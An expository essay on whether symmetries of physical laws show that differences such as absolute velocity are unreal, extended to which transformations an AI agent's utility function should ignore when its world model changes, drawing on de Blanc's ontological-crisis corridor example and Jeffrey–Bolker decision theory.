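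Hamiltonian symmetries preserve energy, so they can't connect rest with oscillation. Boosts aren't Hamiltonian symmetries, because a boost usually changes a system's kinetic energy without changing its potential energy. Hamiltonian symmetries can also connect motions that have nothing of interest in common except their energy. For example, a mass on a spring that is free to move in a plane can go back and forth along a line, reaching 1.41 metres from the centre, or go round in a circle of radius 1 metre. Both motions have an energy of 1 joule, and a Hamiltonian symmetry connects them. The symmetry that changes the shapes of planetary orbits is also Hamiltonian.

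Belot concludes that none of the usual definitions of symmetry supports the inference, and he is pessimistic about finding one that does. He leaves open the possibility that two solutions are always equivalent if the symmetry connecting them is both classical and Hamiltonian. Even if that is right, it would be incomplete, because it would not cover boosts.

A defender of the inference can reply that these are toy systems. A real spring's pull isn't exactly proportional to how far we stretch it, and if we add even a small term such as −q³ to the law, the transformation q → q + A cos t stops being a symmetry. Earman accepts that the laws of more complex systems may not have such symmetries but thinks that simple theories are still a fair test. A rule for interpreting theories should work for simple ones. If it works only for the complete laws of our world, we can't apply it unless we know that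 we have those laws.

### Adding a test of observation

We could see the difference between a mass at rest and one that oscillates, but not between a universe at rest and one in steady motion. The philosophers Jenann Ismael and Bas van Fraassen use this contrast to restrict the inference from a symmetry to the unreality of a difference. As Belot summarises their view, two solutions are equivalent if a symmetry connects them and they also agree, roughly, in what we can directly perceive. Belot describes Shamik Dasgupta as arguing, similarly, that the right notion of symmetry has to involve something like a mental state.

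This gives the right answers for the oscillator and for boosts, but on Belot's summary the laws then have almost no effect on which histories count as equivalent. Ismael and van Fraassen accept the broad definition of symmetry, which includes swaps like T. For any two solutions, some swap connects them, so the first half of their condition always holds and the second half decides every case. Two histories that look alike to us would then be equivalent even if an atom inside a distant star were in a different place in each. To avoid this, we would have to consider not only what people perceive but also what instruments can detect, which depends partly on the laws.

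Dasgupta puts the inference more cautiously in a 2016 paper that Earman quotes. If a feature varies under the symmetries of laws that we have reason to think are true and complete, that is some reason to think the feature isn't real. This version is easier to defend, because a reason can be outweighed. We can see the oscillating mass move, which is a much better reason to believe in its motion than the symmetry is to doubt it.

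### Is absolute velocity unmeasurable because boosts change it?

People often say that nobody can measure absolute velocity because boosts change it but preserve the laws. John T. Roberts (2008), in *A Puzzle about Laws, Symmetries and Measurability*, asks why this symmetry of the laws should imply that absolute velocity can't be measured. He defines an empirical symmetry as a transformation that preserves every quantity that people could in principle measure if the theory were true. In Newton's mechanics, the empirical symmetries are the same transformations as the dynamical symmetries, which preserve the laws, although the two definitions are quite different.

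Newton's laws relate quantities we can measure, such as distances, masses and accelerations, so a transformation that preserves all of these also preserves the laws. But a transformation can also keep the laws true while changing several measurable quantities together, as the symmetry that connects rest with oscillation does. So the fact that boosts preserve the laws doesn't by itself imply that they change only what we can't measure.

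Earman instead says absolute velocity is unmeasurable because Galilean spacetime contains no standard of rest, so there is nothing to measure. Roberts finds this kind of answer circular. We choose Galilean spacetime because we think absolute velocity is surplus. But if we could measure it, we would want to predict and explain the results, and it wouldn't be surplus even if the laws could be stated without it. So the argument from geometry already assumes that we can't measure absolute velocity.

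Roberts's own argument doesn't assume Galilean spacetime. Suppose an absolute speedometer is moving through absolute space at 30 metres per second, and its needle points to 30. The laws also allow the history we get by boosting everything by 50 metres per second in the same direction, in which the speedometer moves at 80. But a boost doesn't change the needle's position relative to the dial, so the needle still points to 30. The laws therefore can't guarantee that the needle shows the true speed, and the instrument isn't reliable even when it happens to be right. The argument fails in Wallace's imaginary world with universal friction, because boosts aren't symmetries there.

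The argument rests on three assumptions about measurement:

1. The laws must guarantee that, when we set up the instrument properly, its reading corresponds to the quantity.
2. Symmetries of the laws must not change whether we have set it up properly.
3. Symmetries of the laws must not change the reading.

An instrument that adds up accelerations shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose someone sets its display to 30 when a ship's true absolute speed is 30 metres per second. When the ship speeds up by 5, the display changes to 35, and it will keep showing the true speed. But in a boosted history where the ship starts at 80, the same display is wrong by 50. The instrument works only if someone first sets it to the right value, and boosts can change whether that value is right. Someone who drops the second assumption could say that this instrument measures absolute velocity, although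 nobody could ever check that it did.

Roberts defends the second and third assumptions by considering how we share results. He imagines that Sally can sense her absolute speed and writes it in a letter to Harry. A boost changes her speed but not the pattern of ink on the paper, so in the boosted history the letter is false. Sally would have information that she couldn't reliably put in writing, although she could write about anything else. We, by contrast, can in principle use any medium we have, including ink on paper, to communicate anything we can find out by looking. Roberts admits that this is a contingent fact about us, but he thinks creatures without this ability would be very different from us.

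This explains well why nobody can measure absolute velocity, and Newton could have accepted all of it. But it leaves open whether absolute velocity exists. To rule it out, we need the separate argument from economy behind SP1.

An absolute quantity may also be knowable, in a sense, even though symmetries change it. Roberts discusses an objection about absolute position, which he credits in part to the philosopher Tim Maudlin. We can point to a place, name it P, and observe that a chair is at P. No observation would tell us whether the whole universe was somewhere else instead, but we do seem to know where the chair is. This doesn't work for velocity, because to find out how fast the chair is moving through absolute space, we would have to identify P again a second later, and we have no way to do that.

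### What do the connected solutions have in common?

Boosted histories share all their distances, durations, relative velocities and accelerations, but an oscillator at rest and one in motion share little except the law they obey. This difference is decisive for motivationalism, an approach that Gomes mentions and associates with the philosopher Thomas Møller-Nielsen. On this view, a symmetry gives us a motive to look for an account of what the solutions it connects have in common, and we may treat them as the same possibility only once we have a clear account. The rival view, interpretationalism, lets us treat them as the same from the start and look for the account afterwards, if at all.

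According to Gomes, the worry about interpretationalism is that anyone can stipulate that two solutions describe the same reality without explaining what that reality is like. He proposes two tests for whether an account is more than a stipulation. The symmetries should be the automorphisms of some natural geometric structure, and it should be possible to state axioms for that structure in terms of the theory's basic physical predicates. He argues that general relativity and the theories behind the standard model of particle physics pass both tests.

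These tests strongly support treating boosts as redundant. Boosts are automorphisms of Galilean spacetime, and *Axiomatization of Galilean Spacetime* starts from three relations, none of which requires a standard of rest.

Planetary orbits show that it isn't enough to find just any quantities that the solutions share. A circular orbit and a long, thin one can have the same energy and period, but a description that gave only those quantities would leave out where the planet is. Earman's demand on defenders of the inference rules out such a description. They must describe the theory's subject in terms that the symmetry doesn't affect, and the new description must predict and explain the phenomena at least as well as the old one did. Nobody can predict an eclipse from a planet's energy, but separations and relative velocities are enough to predict everything that Newton's laws imply about how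 bodies move relative to one another.

### Earman's criterion of determinism

Earman accepts the inference only for gauge symmetries. Physicists usually use the term for transformations that contain arbitrary functions of time or position. These often include transformations that change nothing before noon but change something afterwards, like the varying shifts of Leibnizian spacetime, so they threaten determinism.

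His main example is electromagnetism. Physicists often calculate the electric field E from two further quantities, the potentials φ and A. In one dimension of space, the formula is

E = −∂φ/∂x − ∂A/∂t

Let Λ be any smooth function of position and time, and change the potentials as follows:

φ → φ − ∂Λ/∂t

A → A + ∂Λ/∂x

The formula for E gains two terms, ∂²Λ/∂x∂t and −∂²Λ/∂t∂x, which cancel, so the field is unchanged. If Λ is zero until noon and then starts to grow, the old and new potentials are identical all morning and differ in the afternoon. The laws don't determine which potentials will occur. If potentials were real, then, even the whole past wouldn't determine the future. But if they only help us describe the fields, nothing is undetermined, because the morning's electric and magnetic fields determine the afternoon's.

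Shifts and boosts pose no such threat, because a shift or boost that changes nothing during some period changes nothing at any other time. Earman infers that we have no comparable reason to treat them as redundant, and he raises further difficulties for anyone who does.

One objection to the principle that only invariant quantities are real is that physicists can measure electric fields, which change under boosts. Suppose there is a magnetic field of 1 tesla and no electric field. The magnetic field exerts no force on a charge of 1 coulomb at rest, but it exerts 10 newtons when the charge moves across it at 10 metres per second. An observer travelling with the charge considers it to be at rest, and so attributes the force to an electric field. A defender of the principle can reply that physicists measure the electric field relative to an observer, which stays the same if we boost the observer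 too. Earman thinks this reply rescues the principle by making it murky, because it turns quantities that were meant to be unreal into invariants. But we treat velocity the same way. A speed camera measures a car's velocity relative to the road, and we don't take this as a measurement of absolute velocity.

The direction of time raises another difficulty. If all the fundamental laws were symmetric under time reversal, running the twentieth century backwards would give another solution, and the inference would make the two solutions the same reality. It would then be a fact that the Second World War came between the First World War and the Korean War, but not that the First World War came first. Earman allows that a defender might accept this or find some other basis for the order of events. Roberts mentions one such basis in a footnote, which is that we may only ever detect the direction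 of time relative to some process, such as the formation of records. In both histories, the Korean War's veterans have memories of the First World War, and nobody in 1914 has memories of the Korean War. If "earlier" means "in the direction of the events that memories are about", the First World War is earlier in both.

Earman also asks how a redundancy in our descriptions could have consequences as substantial as the conservation of momentum. Noether proved that a continuous symmetry of the Lagrangian implies a conserved quantity, such as momentum for shifts in space or energy for shifts in time. But gauge symmetries give only trivial conservation laws. In electromagnetism without charges, for example, the conserved quantity is always zero.

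Theories that actually remove shifts or rotations fit this pattern. The Barbour–Bertotti theory sets the total angular momentum to zero, and in the Lagrangian that uses only relative velocities, the total momentum is zero whatever the particles do. But a defender can explain the conservation of momentum without appealing to redundancy. If the force between two bodies comes from a potential energy that depends only on their separation, the forces on them are equal and opposite, so one body gains whatever momentum the other loses. This is a substantial fact about forces, and it holds whether or not there are absolute positions.

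Earman himself points out the most serious problem for his criterion. Using a method from the physicist Rafael Sorkin, he rewrites electromagnetism so that the geometry of spacetime is a variable field, with a law requiring it to be flat. We can then rearrange the points of spacetime however we like, as long as we drag the geometry along with the electric and magnetic fields. These rearrangements contain arbitrary functions, so they count as gauge symmetries. A boost is one of them, and since it leaves flat geometry unchanged, it has the same effect as boosting the fields alone. The criterion therefore classifies boosts as redundant in this version of the theory but not in the usual one.

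Earman suggests that the two versions may be different theories, because the rewriting introduces an extra field. But he also describes a simpler version without that field, which looks like the old theory in a different form. He says something has gone badly wrong if the question depends on what counts as a mathematical trick. As things stand, determinism is a good reason to regard some differences as unreal, but its absence in one formulation doesn't show that the remaining differences are real.

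### Galileo's ship

So far we have applied each transformation to everything at once. Galileo's example, like Clarke's, is a closed cabin on a ship, where nobody can tell smooth sailing from rest. If we instead boost the ship but not the shore, the boost is still a symmetry of everything that happens in the cabin. Yet the difference it makes is real, because the ship will eventually reach another port.

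We can represent the ship as a force-free particle with position x. Its law is ẍ = 0, and some combination of shifts and boosts turns any solution into any other. Belot accepts that all the solutions are equivalent, since nothing remains of the theory once we remove differences of position and velocity. Gryb (2025), in *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, thinks that if they were equivalent, the way people use the equation would make no sense. It can describe a ship crossing a harbour or a tool floating in an orbiting spacecraft, and these descriptions have empirical content.

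Both can be right, because they are describing different systems. If the particle is the whole universe, there is nothing for its position to be relative to, but if the particle is a ship, x is its distance from a shore that the equation doesn't mention. The equation is the same in both cases, so no definition based only on the equation can give both answers. That is why Belot's search among mathematical definitions was unlikely to succeed.

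Gryb calls the search "Belot's Problem", and his solution combines mathematical conditions with conditions about what people can know. It develops the physicist Paul Dirac's method of identifying gauge symmetries by finding quantities whose future the laws leave undetermined. Gryb adds that we have to specify what the model represents, which of its features matter for the purpose, and under what conditions it applies. Roughly, a difference counts as gauge if both the laws and the phenomena leave it undetermined. We can treat boosts as gauge when the cabin's windows are closed, because the ship's velocity relative to the shore is then irrelevant to any model of what happens inside, but we can't do so when someone opens a window.

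Boosts are a symmetry of the cabin only if its contents hardly interact with the shore, so the laws matter as well as whether passengers can see out. For example, the needle of a compass on board would turn as the ship passed a large magnet on the quay. Gryb credits the physicist Carlo Rovelli with the related point that a gauge symmetry of an isolated system limits how that system can interact with anything else.

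On this approach, the same transformation can be gauge in one context and not in another. That suits Gryb, who wants to decide which differences a model should represent and tries to avoid conclusions about what is physically real. Someone who wants to know whether absolute velocity exists therefore needs a further premise, such as that a difference is unreal if no one could detect it from any position and no law depends on it.

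### From planetary orbits to the size of the universe

Gryb applies the approach to a symmetry of planetary motion, though not the one that changes an orbit's shape. His symmetry is the rescaling behind Kepler's rule,

t → at

r → a^(2/3) r

where r is the planet's distance from the Sun. In the earlier example of this rule, where a is 8, the planet moves at half its old speed at four times the distance, so its angular momentum doubles.

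For a planet in our solar system, this is a real difference. We can use the other planets and their motions as rulers and clocks to tell that one orbit is wider and slower than another. But if the Sun and one planet were alone, with no other rulers or clocks, Gryb thinks we could justifiably count the rescaling as gauge. We would then have to accept that the planet's angular momentum is not observable, although its direction from the Sun is.

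There is nothing outside the universe to measure it by. Gryb quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who imagined that everything in the world, including his bed, his body and his measuring rods, grew a thousand times larger overnight, and that he noticed nothing in the morning. The equations that cosmologists use for the expansion of the universe don't depend on its absolute size, and any law that did would require information we could never have. Gryb concludes that the overall size of the universe is redundant.

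Gryb thinks the size of the universe is redundant, but not its expansion. The Hubble parameter is the rate at which distances between galaxies grow, divided by those distances. If a distance of 100 units grows by 7 units per unit of time, the ratio is 0.07. Doubling all lengths changes these numbers to 200 and 14, but the ratio is still 0.07. We can measure the expansion because it stretches the light that reaches us from distant galaxies. Gryb therefore removes the size of the universe from the theory and keeps its proportional rate of growth, much as Galilean spacetime removes absolute velocity and keeps acceleration.

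Mechanics normally pairs each position with a momentum, but here only one member of a pair is removed. The remaining equations resemble those of a system with friction, and there is no longer one natural way to measure the size of a set of solutions. Gryb uses these features to propose an explanation of why so many processes in the universe run in only one direction in time.

Poincaré's example requires every measuring rod to grow along with everything else. Like the scaling of orbits, it fails if there are springs with a natural length, or atoms whose size the laws fix. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that no law relevant to the universe as a whole contains a fixed length. Gryb supports this assumption for the equations of cosmology, which describe matter on the largest scales and do not include atoms.

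## Which transformations should a utility function ignore?

An agent that gives up absolute velocity also has to give up any goal that depends on it. To test whether a goal survives, let g be any transformation in the group and x any state or history in the agent's world model. The utility function U passes if

U(gx) = U(x)

for every g and every x.

This condition holds exactly when U has one value on each orbit. If it holds and x and y are in the same orbit, then some g turns x into y, so U(y) = U(gx) = U(x), and we can give the orbit the utility of any of its members. Conversely, if U(x) depends only on which orbit x is in, then U(gx) = U(x), because x and gx are in the same orbit. For the two particles on a line, the utility functions that pass the test for shifts are therefore exactly the functions of the separation.

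An agent with such a utility function is indifferent between x and gx, but they can still be different possibilities. Suppose a doctor has two patients, Anna and Ben, one of whom needs an injection. She cares about them equally, so it is as bad for Anna to be ill and Ben well as the other way round. But if she treated these as a single possibility, she wouldn't know whom to inject. Her world model should therefore distinguish the two cases, even though her utility function should ignore the swap. In general, a utility function has to ignore every redundancy, and it may ignore some real differences as well.

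### Indifference and preserved ranking

Decision analysts often use the word "invariant" for a weaker condition. Chudziak and Wójcik, in *Periodic Solutions in Multivariate Invariance Arguments*, count a utility function as invariant if transforming all the outcomes leaves the agent's preferences between gambles the same. Since two utility functions represent the same preferences only if one is a positive affine rescaling of the other, the weaker condition is

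U(gx) = kU(x) + l

where k is positive and neither k nor l depends on x. Indifference is the special case in which k is 1 and l is 0.

Suppose an agent's utility is a ship's velocity along a line, so U = v. A boost by u changes the utility from v to v + u, which satisfies the weaker condition with k = 1 and l = u. The agent still ranks its options in the same order. If it prefers 7 metres per second to 3, then after a boost of 10 metres per second it prefers 17 to 13.

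Yet this goal has no meaning in Galilean spacetime. The agent prefers a universe in which the ship moves at 13 metres per second to one in which it moves at 3, even if the only difference is that everything has been boosted by 10 metres per second. Boosts can take any velocity to any other, so all velocities are in one orbit, and a function of v alone can satisfy U(gx) = U(x) only if it is constant.

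Many goals that favour speed fail even the weaker condition. For example, U = v/(1 + |v|) rises with v but never reaches 1. An agent with this utility prefers a certain 1 metre per second (utility 0.5) to an even chance of 0 or 3 (expected utility 0.375). If we boost all three velocities by 10 metres per second, the certain 11 has a utility of 0.9167, and the even chance of 10 or 13 has an expected utility of 0.9188. The agent now prefers the gamble, although it still ranks the three velocities in the same order.

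*Invariant Utility Functions and Certain Equivalent Transformations* describes the weaker condition in terms of a gamble's certain equivalent, which is the sure outcome the agent finds as good as the gamble. The condition holds if transforming all of a gamble's outcomes transforms its certain equivalent in the same way. When U = v, the even chance of 0 or 3 has a certain equivalent of 1.5, which the boost changes to 11.5. For the agent in the last paragraph, the certain equivalent goes from 0.6 to 11.32 instead of the 10.6 that the condition requires.

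A theorem by A. E. Abbas, which Chudziak and Wójcik cite, identifies all the continuous utility functions that satisfy the weaker condition for shifts of every size. In the case of a single velocity, they are

U = cv + d

U = ae^(cv) + d

where a, c and d are constants. If we require the condition only for boosts of one fixed size, many more functions satisfy it, because we can add a wave that repeats at that interval. For boosts of exactly 1 metre per second, one such function is v + 0.1 sin(2πv). We therefore have to apply the test to the whole group and not just to one example from it.

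For some transformations, the two conditions are equivalent. A mirror reflection undoes itself if we apply it twice, so the weaker condition implies

U(x) = k²U(x) + kl + l

for every x. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, this is possible only if k = 1 and l = 0. The conditions are also equivalent for any utility function that has both an upper and a lower limit. If l were not zero when k = 1, repeating the transformation would add l again and again until the utility passed one of the limits. If k were not 1, repeating the transformation or its inverse would multiply differences in utility until they were too large. An agent can therefore preserve its ranking of gambles without being indifferent only if its utilities have no limit in at least one direction, as with U = v.

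### A goal that survives

The agent that likes speed can keep most of what it wanted by caring about the velocity the ship gains after the start,

G = v(T) − v(0)

where T is the time at which the agent judges the result. A ship that accelerates from 3 to 7 metres per second gains 4, and so does its boosted counterpart, which accelerates from 13 to 17. In three dimensions, we would use the size of the gain, because rotations change its direction.

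All the agent's options begin at the ship's present velocity, so v(T) and G differ by the same constant in each of them, and the agent makes the same choices as before. This kind of repair works for any utility function with k = 1, as long as each history contains a reference point. The transformation adds l to the utility at the reference point too, so subtracting that utility removes l.

The invariance condition doesn't determine which reference point to use. Suppose the ship is drifting beside a buoy. It can use its engine to gain 4 metres per second, or push off from the buoy to gain 3 while the buoy recoils at 2. The engine increases the ship's velocity more from its starting value, but pushing off gives it a greater velocity relative to the buoy, 5 instead of 4. Both quantities are invariant under boosts. One reason to prefer measuring from the start is that the agent would have chosen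 the engine when it still believed in absolute velocity.

### Translating a utility function into a new model

In these examples, the agent already knows how its old states correspond to the new ones. De Blanc proposes a method for finding the correspondence when the agent has only the two models.

Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Another matrix, A, gives the probabilities of the signals the agent receives in each state. The actions and signals are the same in both models because they depend on the agent's body and not on its beliefs.

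The translation is a stochastic map φ, which takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The new utility function, U∘φ, applies φ to a new state and then averages the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. If φ sends a new state to two old states with equal probability, and their utilities are 0 and 10, the new state has a utility of 5.

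De Blanc wants φ to depend on how the models work and not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the two models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly do so. To measure the match, he adds a map ψ from the old model to the new one. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) Using the subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, we want

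ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ

φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀φ ≈ A₁

A₁ψ ≈ A₀

The top line means we can predict an action's result in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, predicting there, and translating back. The second line is the same condition with the two models swapped. The last two lines require each state and its translation to produce similar signals.

The method scores the approximations by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model gives the possible results probabilities p and the translation gives them probabilities q, the divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q). It is zero if the two agree and infinite if the translation gives zero probability to a result that has positive probability in the model. For example, if the model gives a signal a probability of 1 and the translation gives it ½, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. De Blanc's program adds the divergences for every state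 and adjusts φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible. His printed formula for the signals contains an error, since it multiplies matrices whose sizes don't match, but his prose describes the comparisons given here.

A reader in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, asks why de Blanc chose this measure, which changes if we exchange p and q. In the example above, the exchange would turn 0.69 into infinity. De Blanc doesn't explain the choice, and he describes his whole method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

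De Blanc tested it on an agent in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran his program ten times from random starting values, and the table shows the best map it found. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, which is to be as far right as possible. For that goal, each old cell's utility is its number.

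| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which seems correct. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old cells, which each come back at least 85 per cent of the time, but the new middle cell comes back only 28 per cent of the time because the old corridor has no middle cell.

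The example is easy because each end of the corridor has its own signal. If φ mapped the new right end anywhere but the old right end, it would predict the wrong signal with some probability, which would raise the total. The agent's senses therefore determine what happens to its goal.

### A corridor with identical ends

We can remove this help by making both ends of the four-cell corridor produce the same signal and replacing the actions "left" and "right" with "towards the nearer end" and "away from it". Moving towards the nearer end takes cell 2 to cell 1 and cell 3 to cell 4, and has no effect at the ends. Moving away takes cell 1 to cell 2, cell 2 to cell 3, cell 3 to cell 2 and cell 4 to cell 3. Reflecting the corridor swaps cell 1 with cell 4 and cell 2 with cell 3 but preserves all the signals and the effects of the actions, so it is an automorphism of the model.

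Let R be the matrix for this reflection. Since the reflection is an automorphism and undoes itself,

RT₀ˣR = T₀ˣ, A₀R = A₀ and RR = I

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Take any maps φ and ψ between this corridor and any new model, and replace them with Rφ and ψR. In the translations from the old model to the new one, the reflections cancel or have no effect:

(ψR)T₀ˣ(Rφ) = ψT₀ˣφ

A₀(Rφ) = A₀φ

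The translations in the other direction become R(φT₁ˣψ)R and (A₁ψ)R. These contain the same numbers with the old cells relabelled. We compare them with T₀ˣ and A₀, which the relabelling doesn't change, so the divergence sums the same terms in a different order and is exactly the same for the reflected maps as for the originals.

The two maps give the agent different goals. The old utilities are (0, 0, 0, 1), and reflecting them gives (1, 0, 0, 0). In the simplest case, the new model is an exact copy of the old one. The total divergence is then zero whether we match each cell with its copy or with its mirror image, but the first map keeps the goal at the right end and the second moves it to the left end. De Blanc's requirement that identical models should match exactly doesn't rule out either map, because both are exact matches.

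An equal mixture of the two maps would give both ends a utility of ½, but it predicts movements badly. It adds 0.69 to the total for each of the four cells, for both actions and in both directions of translation, which comes to about 11.1. A program that minimises the total will therefore settle on one end or the other, depending on its random starting values.

The choice affects what the agent does. If it believes it is in cell 3 and wants to be at the right end, it should move towards the nearer end. If the translation moves its goal to the left end but doesn't change its believed position, it should first move away from the nearer end. We could often prevent this by requiring the translation to match the agent's current beliefs as well as the models. A translation that reflected the goal would then have to reflect the agent's believed position too, and the best action would be the same.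 This requirement doesn't help an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be in any cell.

Earman's principles suggest a diagnosis. He wrote about laws and geometry, not about values, and de Blanc doesn't draw on him, so the following two principles are an extension of Earman's view:

- VP1: Any transformation that preserves both the laws and the utility function is an automorphism of the world model.
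- VP2: Any automorphism of the world model preserves the utility function.

The agent in the altered corridor violates VP2, just as the particle oscillating about an unmarked point violates SP2. The agent's goal depends on a distinction between the ends that its model doesn't contain. We can add the distinction, for instance by putting a lamp at the right end, or decide that it is unreal and give both ends the same utility. We can't determine which to do from the model alone.

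VP1, like SP1, is a principle of economy. If an agent cares only about relative motion and believes Newton's laws, boosts preserve everything it uses to predict and evaluate, so it has no use for absolute rest. But an agent has more reason for caution than a physicist, because it might later discover that one of its goals depends on the structure it discarded.

### Four rules for choosing the group

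VP2 is useful only once we know which structure belongs in the model. We could choose the transformations that a utility function should ignore by one of four rules:

- The symmetry rule: ignore every dynamical symmetry.
- The observation rule: ignore every dynamical symmetry that also preserves what the agent observes.
- The marking rule: mark the features of the model that the agent values, and ignore the automorphisms of the marked model.
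- The reflection rule: ignore every difference that the agent would disown after thinking carefully about it.

The table applies these rules to four transformations, assuming Newton's laws. The boost and the mirror image apply to the whole universe, including everyone in it. Time reversal runs the entire history backwards. The swap exchanges Anna's and Ben's states of health but leaves their names and families unchanged. It assumes that their bodies work in the same way.

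| Rule | Boost | Mirror image | Time reversal | Swap of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Observation | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore, unless the order of observations counts apart from memory | Don't ignore if the agent will learn who is ill |
| Marking | Ignore unless absolute velocity is marked | Ignore unless left or right is marked | Ignore unless earlier or later is marked | Ignore unless one of the people is marked |
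| Reflection | Probably ignore | Probably ignore | Depends on why the order matters to the agent | Depends on whether the agent is impartial |

The symmetry rule ignores too much, although it isn't circular. Anna's mother would have to be indifferent between her daughter's illness and a stranger's simply because human bodies obey the same laws. Perhaps people should be impartial, but the laws of motion are no evidence for that ethical claim. The rule also makes values depend on unrelated discoveries in physics. In 1957, physicists found that some radioactive decays distinguish left from right. Under the rule, people should not have cared before then whether everyone's heart was on the left or the right. Afterwards they could have cared, although the discovery had nothing to do with hearts.

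The observation rule gives better results. No one can detect a boost of the whole universe, and in a mirror-image universe people would still use the word "left" for the side their hearts were on. Anna's mother, by contrast, can find out which patient is ill. But suppose Anna has emigrated and her mother will never hear from her again. The swap then changes nothing her mother will ever observe, yet it seems wrong for her mother to stop caring. This resembles de Blanc's objection to defining utility over an agent's own inputs. We can improve the rule by counting what anyone could observe, since Anna will notice whether she is ill.

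Even with this improvement, time reversal is a hard case. Suppose someone wants her life to get better as it goes on. If she means that the happy years should have later dates than the unhappy ones, time reversal changes whether she gets what she wants. But she may instead mean that she should remember the unhappy years during the happy ones. Running history backwards preserves this, as it preserves the Korean War veterans' memories. She could therefore state her preference in terms of the direction of memory instead of dates, just as the agent that liked speed replaced velocity with velocity gained.

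The marking rule is circular if we use the utility function to decide what to mark. An automorphism of the marked model has to preserve whatever is marked, so the utility function passes the test automatically. The agent with U = v would mark absolute velocity, so boosts would no longer be automorphisms and the agent would find nothing wrong with its goal. The rule is more useful if the agent's designers choose the marks for independent reasons. They might mark the temperature of a room but not its position in absolute space. They would still need a way to find the marked features in a new model. For example, if we mark the right end of the altered corridor, the reflection is no longer an automorphism of the old model, but we still don't know which end to mark in the new one.

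The reflection rule assumes that a person's values would converge to some utility function if they had enough time and resources to reflect, which is how *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the differences someone disowns may depend on the order in which they hear the arguments. The rule is also partly circular, because people have to use the values they are revising to judge which to keep. Clarke reflected at length on the motion of the universe and still thought its velocity was real. And the differences someone disowns may not form a group, for instance if they disown short shifts but not long ones.

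Physicists can check a proposed symmetry by experiment, but there is no comparable check for values. *Moral gauge theory*, a speculative online essay, proposes a reward function for AI systems that would stay the same when we switch from one moral framework to another, as electric and magnetic fields stay the same when we change the potentials in certain ways. This is meant to keep the function reliable in unfamiliar situations. The essay concedes that we would not know which symmetries were correct, because we have "no measurable feedback from the moral realm". It suggests starting with cases such as two phrases that mean nearly the same thing, which should receive similar evaluations. That example is plausible because the difference is in the wording. But two moral frameworks that disagree about whether to lie to save a life seem to differ in more than wording, so treating them as equivalent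 would ignore a real disagreement.

The improved observation rule is the best of the four for deciding which distinctions to remove from a world model. But it can't justify a doctor's impartiality between her patients, because the differences between them are real. We have to rely on something like the reflection rule, despite its faults, to decide which real differences a utility function should ignore.

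### Preferences over events instead of worlds

So far we have assumed that a utility function assigns a number to each complete state or history. Abram Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that it need not. He criticises what he calls "reductive utility", the view that utility is a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the world. On that view, if an agent values beauty in a universe made of quarks, its utility function must be able to compute beauty from an arrangement of quarks.

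Demski prefers a theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which agents assign values to events. An event here is anything that could be true, such as "the room is warm", however much it leaves open. A world would be an event that leaves nothing open, but the theory doesn't need there to be any. The main requirement is that the values fit together. If A is any further event that may or may not happen along with E, then

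U(E) = [P(E and A) U(E and A) + P(E and not A) U(E and not A)] / P(E)

where P is the agent's probability for an event. The value of E is therefore an average over the ways in which E could be true, weighted by how likely they are.

Demski also gives an example in which an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. If the agent hasn't pressed the button yet, its utility can't be determined from its history so far, however long that is. But the agent can still assign a value to the event "not pressed so far". If it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button and ¼ that it will do so on the first day, its expected utility is 0 at the start. After a day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls from ½ to ⅓, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3.

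The theory offers a way to find a single value for each orbit, although Demski doesn't apply it to spacetime. Suppose the agent with U = v, before it gives up absolute velocity, thinks the ship is equally likely to have started at 3 or 13 metres per second. If the ship gains 4, its final velocity is 7 or 17, so the event "the ship gains 4" has a value of 12. The event "the ship gains 5" has a value of 13. The agent can then stop believing in absolute velocity and keep these two values. It prefers larger gains, which is the goal we found earlier by subtracting v(0).

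This result depends on the agent's old beliefs about a quantity that turned out not to exist. It holds whenever the agent thought the starting velocity was unrelated to the gain. If the agent had instead believed that ships that gain 5 always start at 3 and ships that gain 4 always start at 13, the values would be 8 and 17, and it would prefer the smaller gain for a reason that no longer makes sense. In the altered corridor, an agent that considers the ends equally likely gives the event "at an end" a value of ½ and no longer has to choose between the ends.

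The Jeffrey–Bolker theory also has a redundancy. In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski represents each event by two numbers, its probability P and the product Q of its probability and its value. If we plot these pairs as points on a graph, we can rotate the graph, within limits, without changing which events the agent prefers. In his example, an agent chooses between a path to the left and one to the right, with values of 0.25 and −0.25. Rotating the graph by 30 degrees changes these to about 0.97 and 0.29. The agent still goes left, but the rotated probabilities make going left evidence about which kind of world it is in. According to a comment on *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, the probabilities become unique if we add further conditions, such as that utilities have no upper or lower limit.

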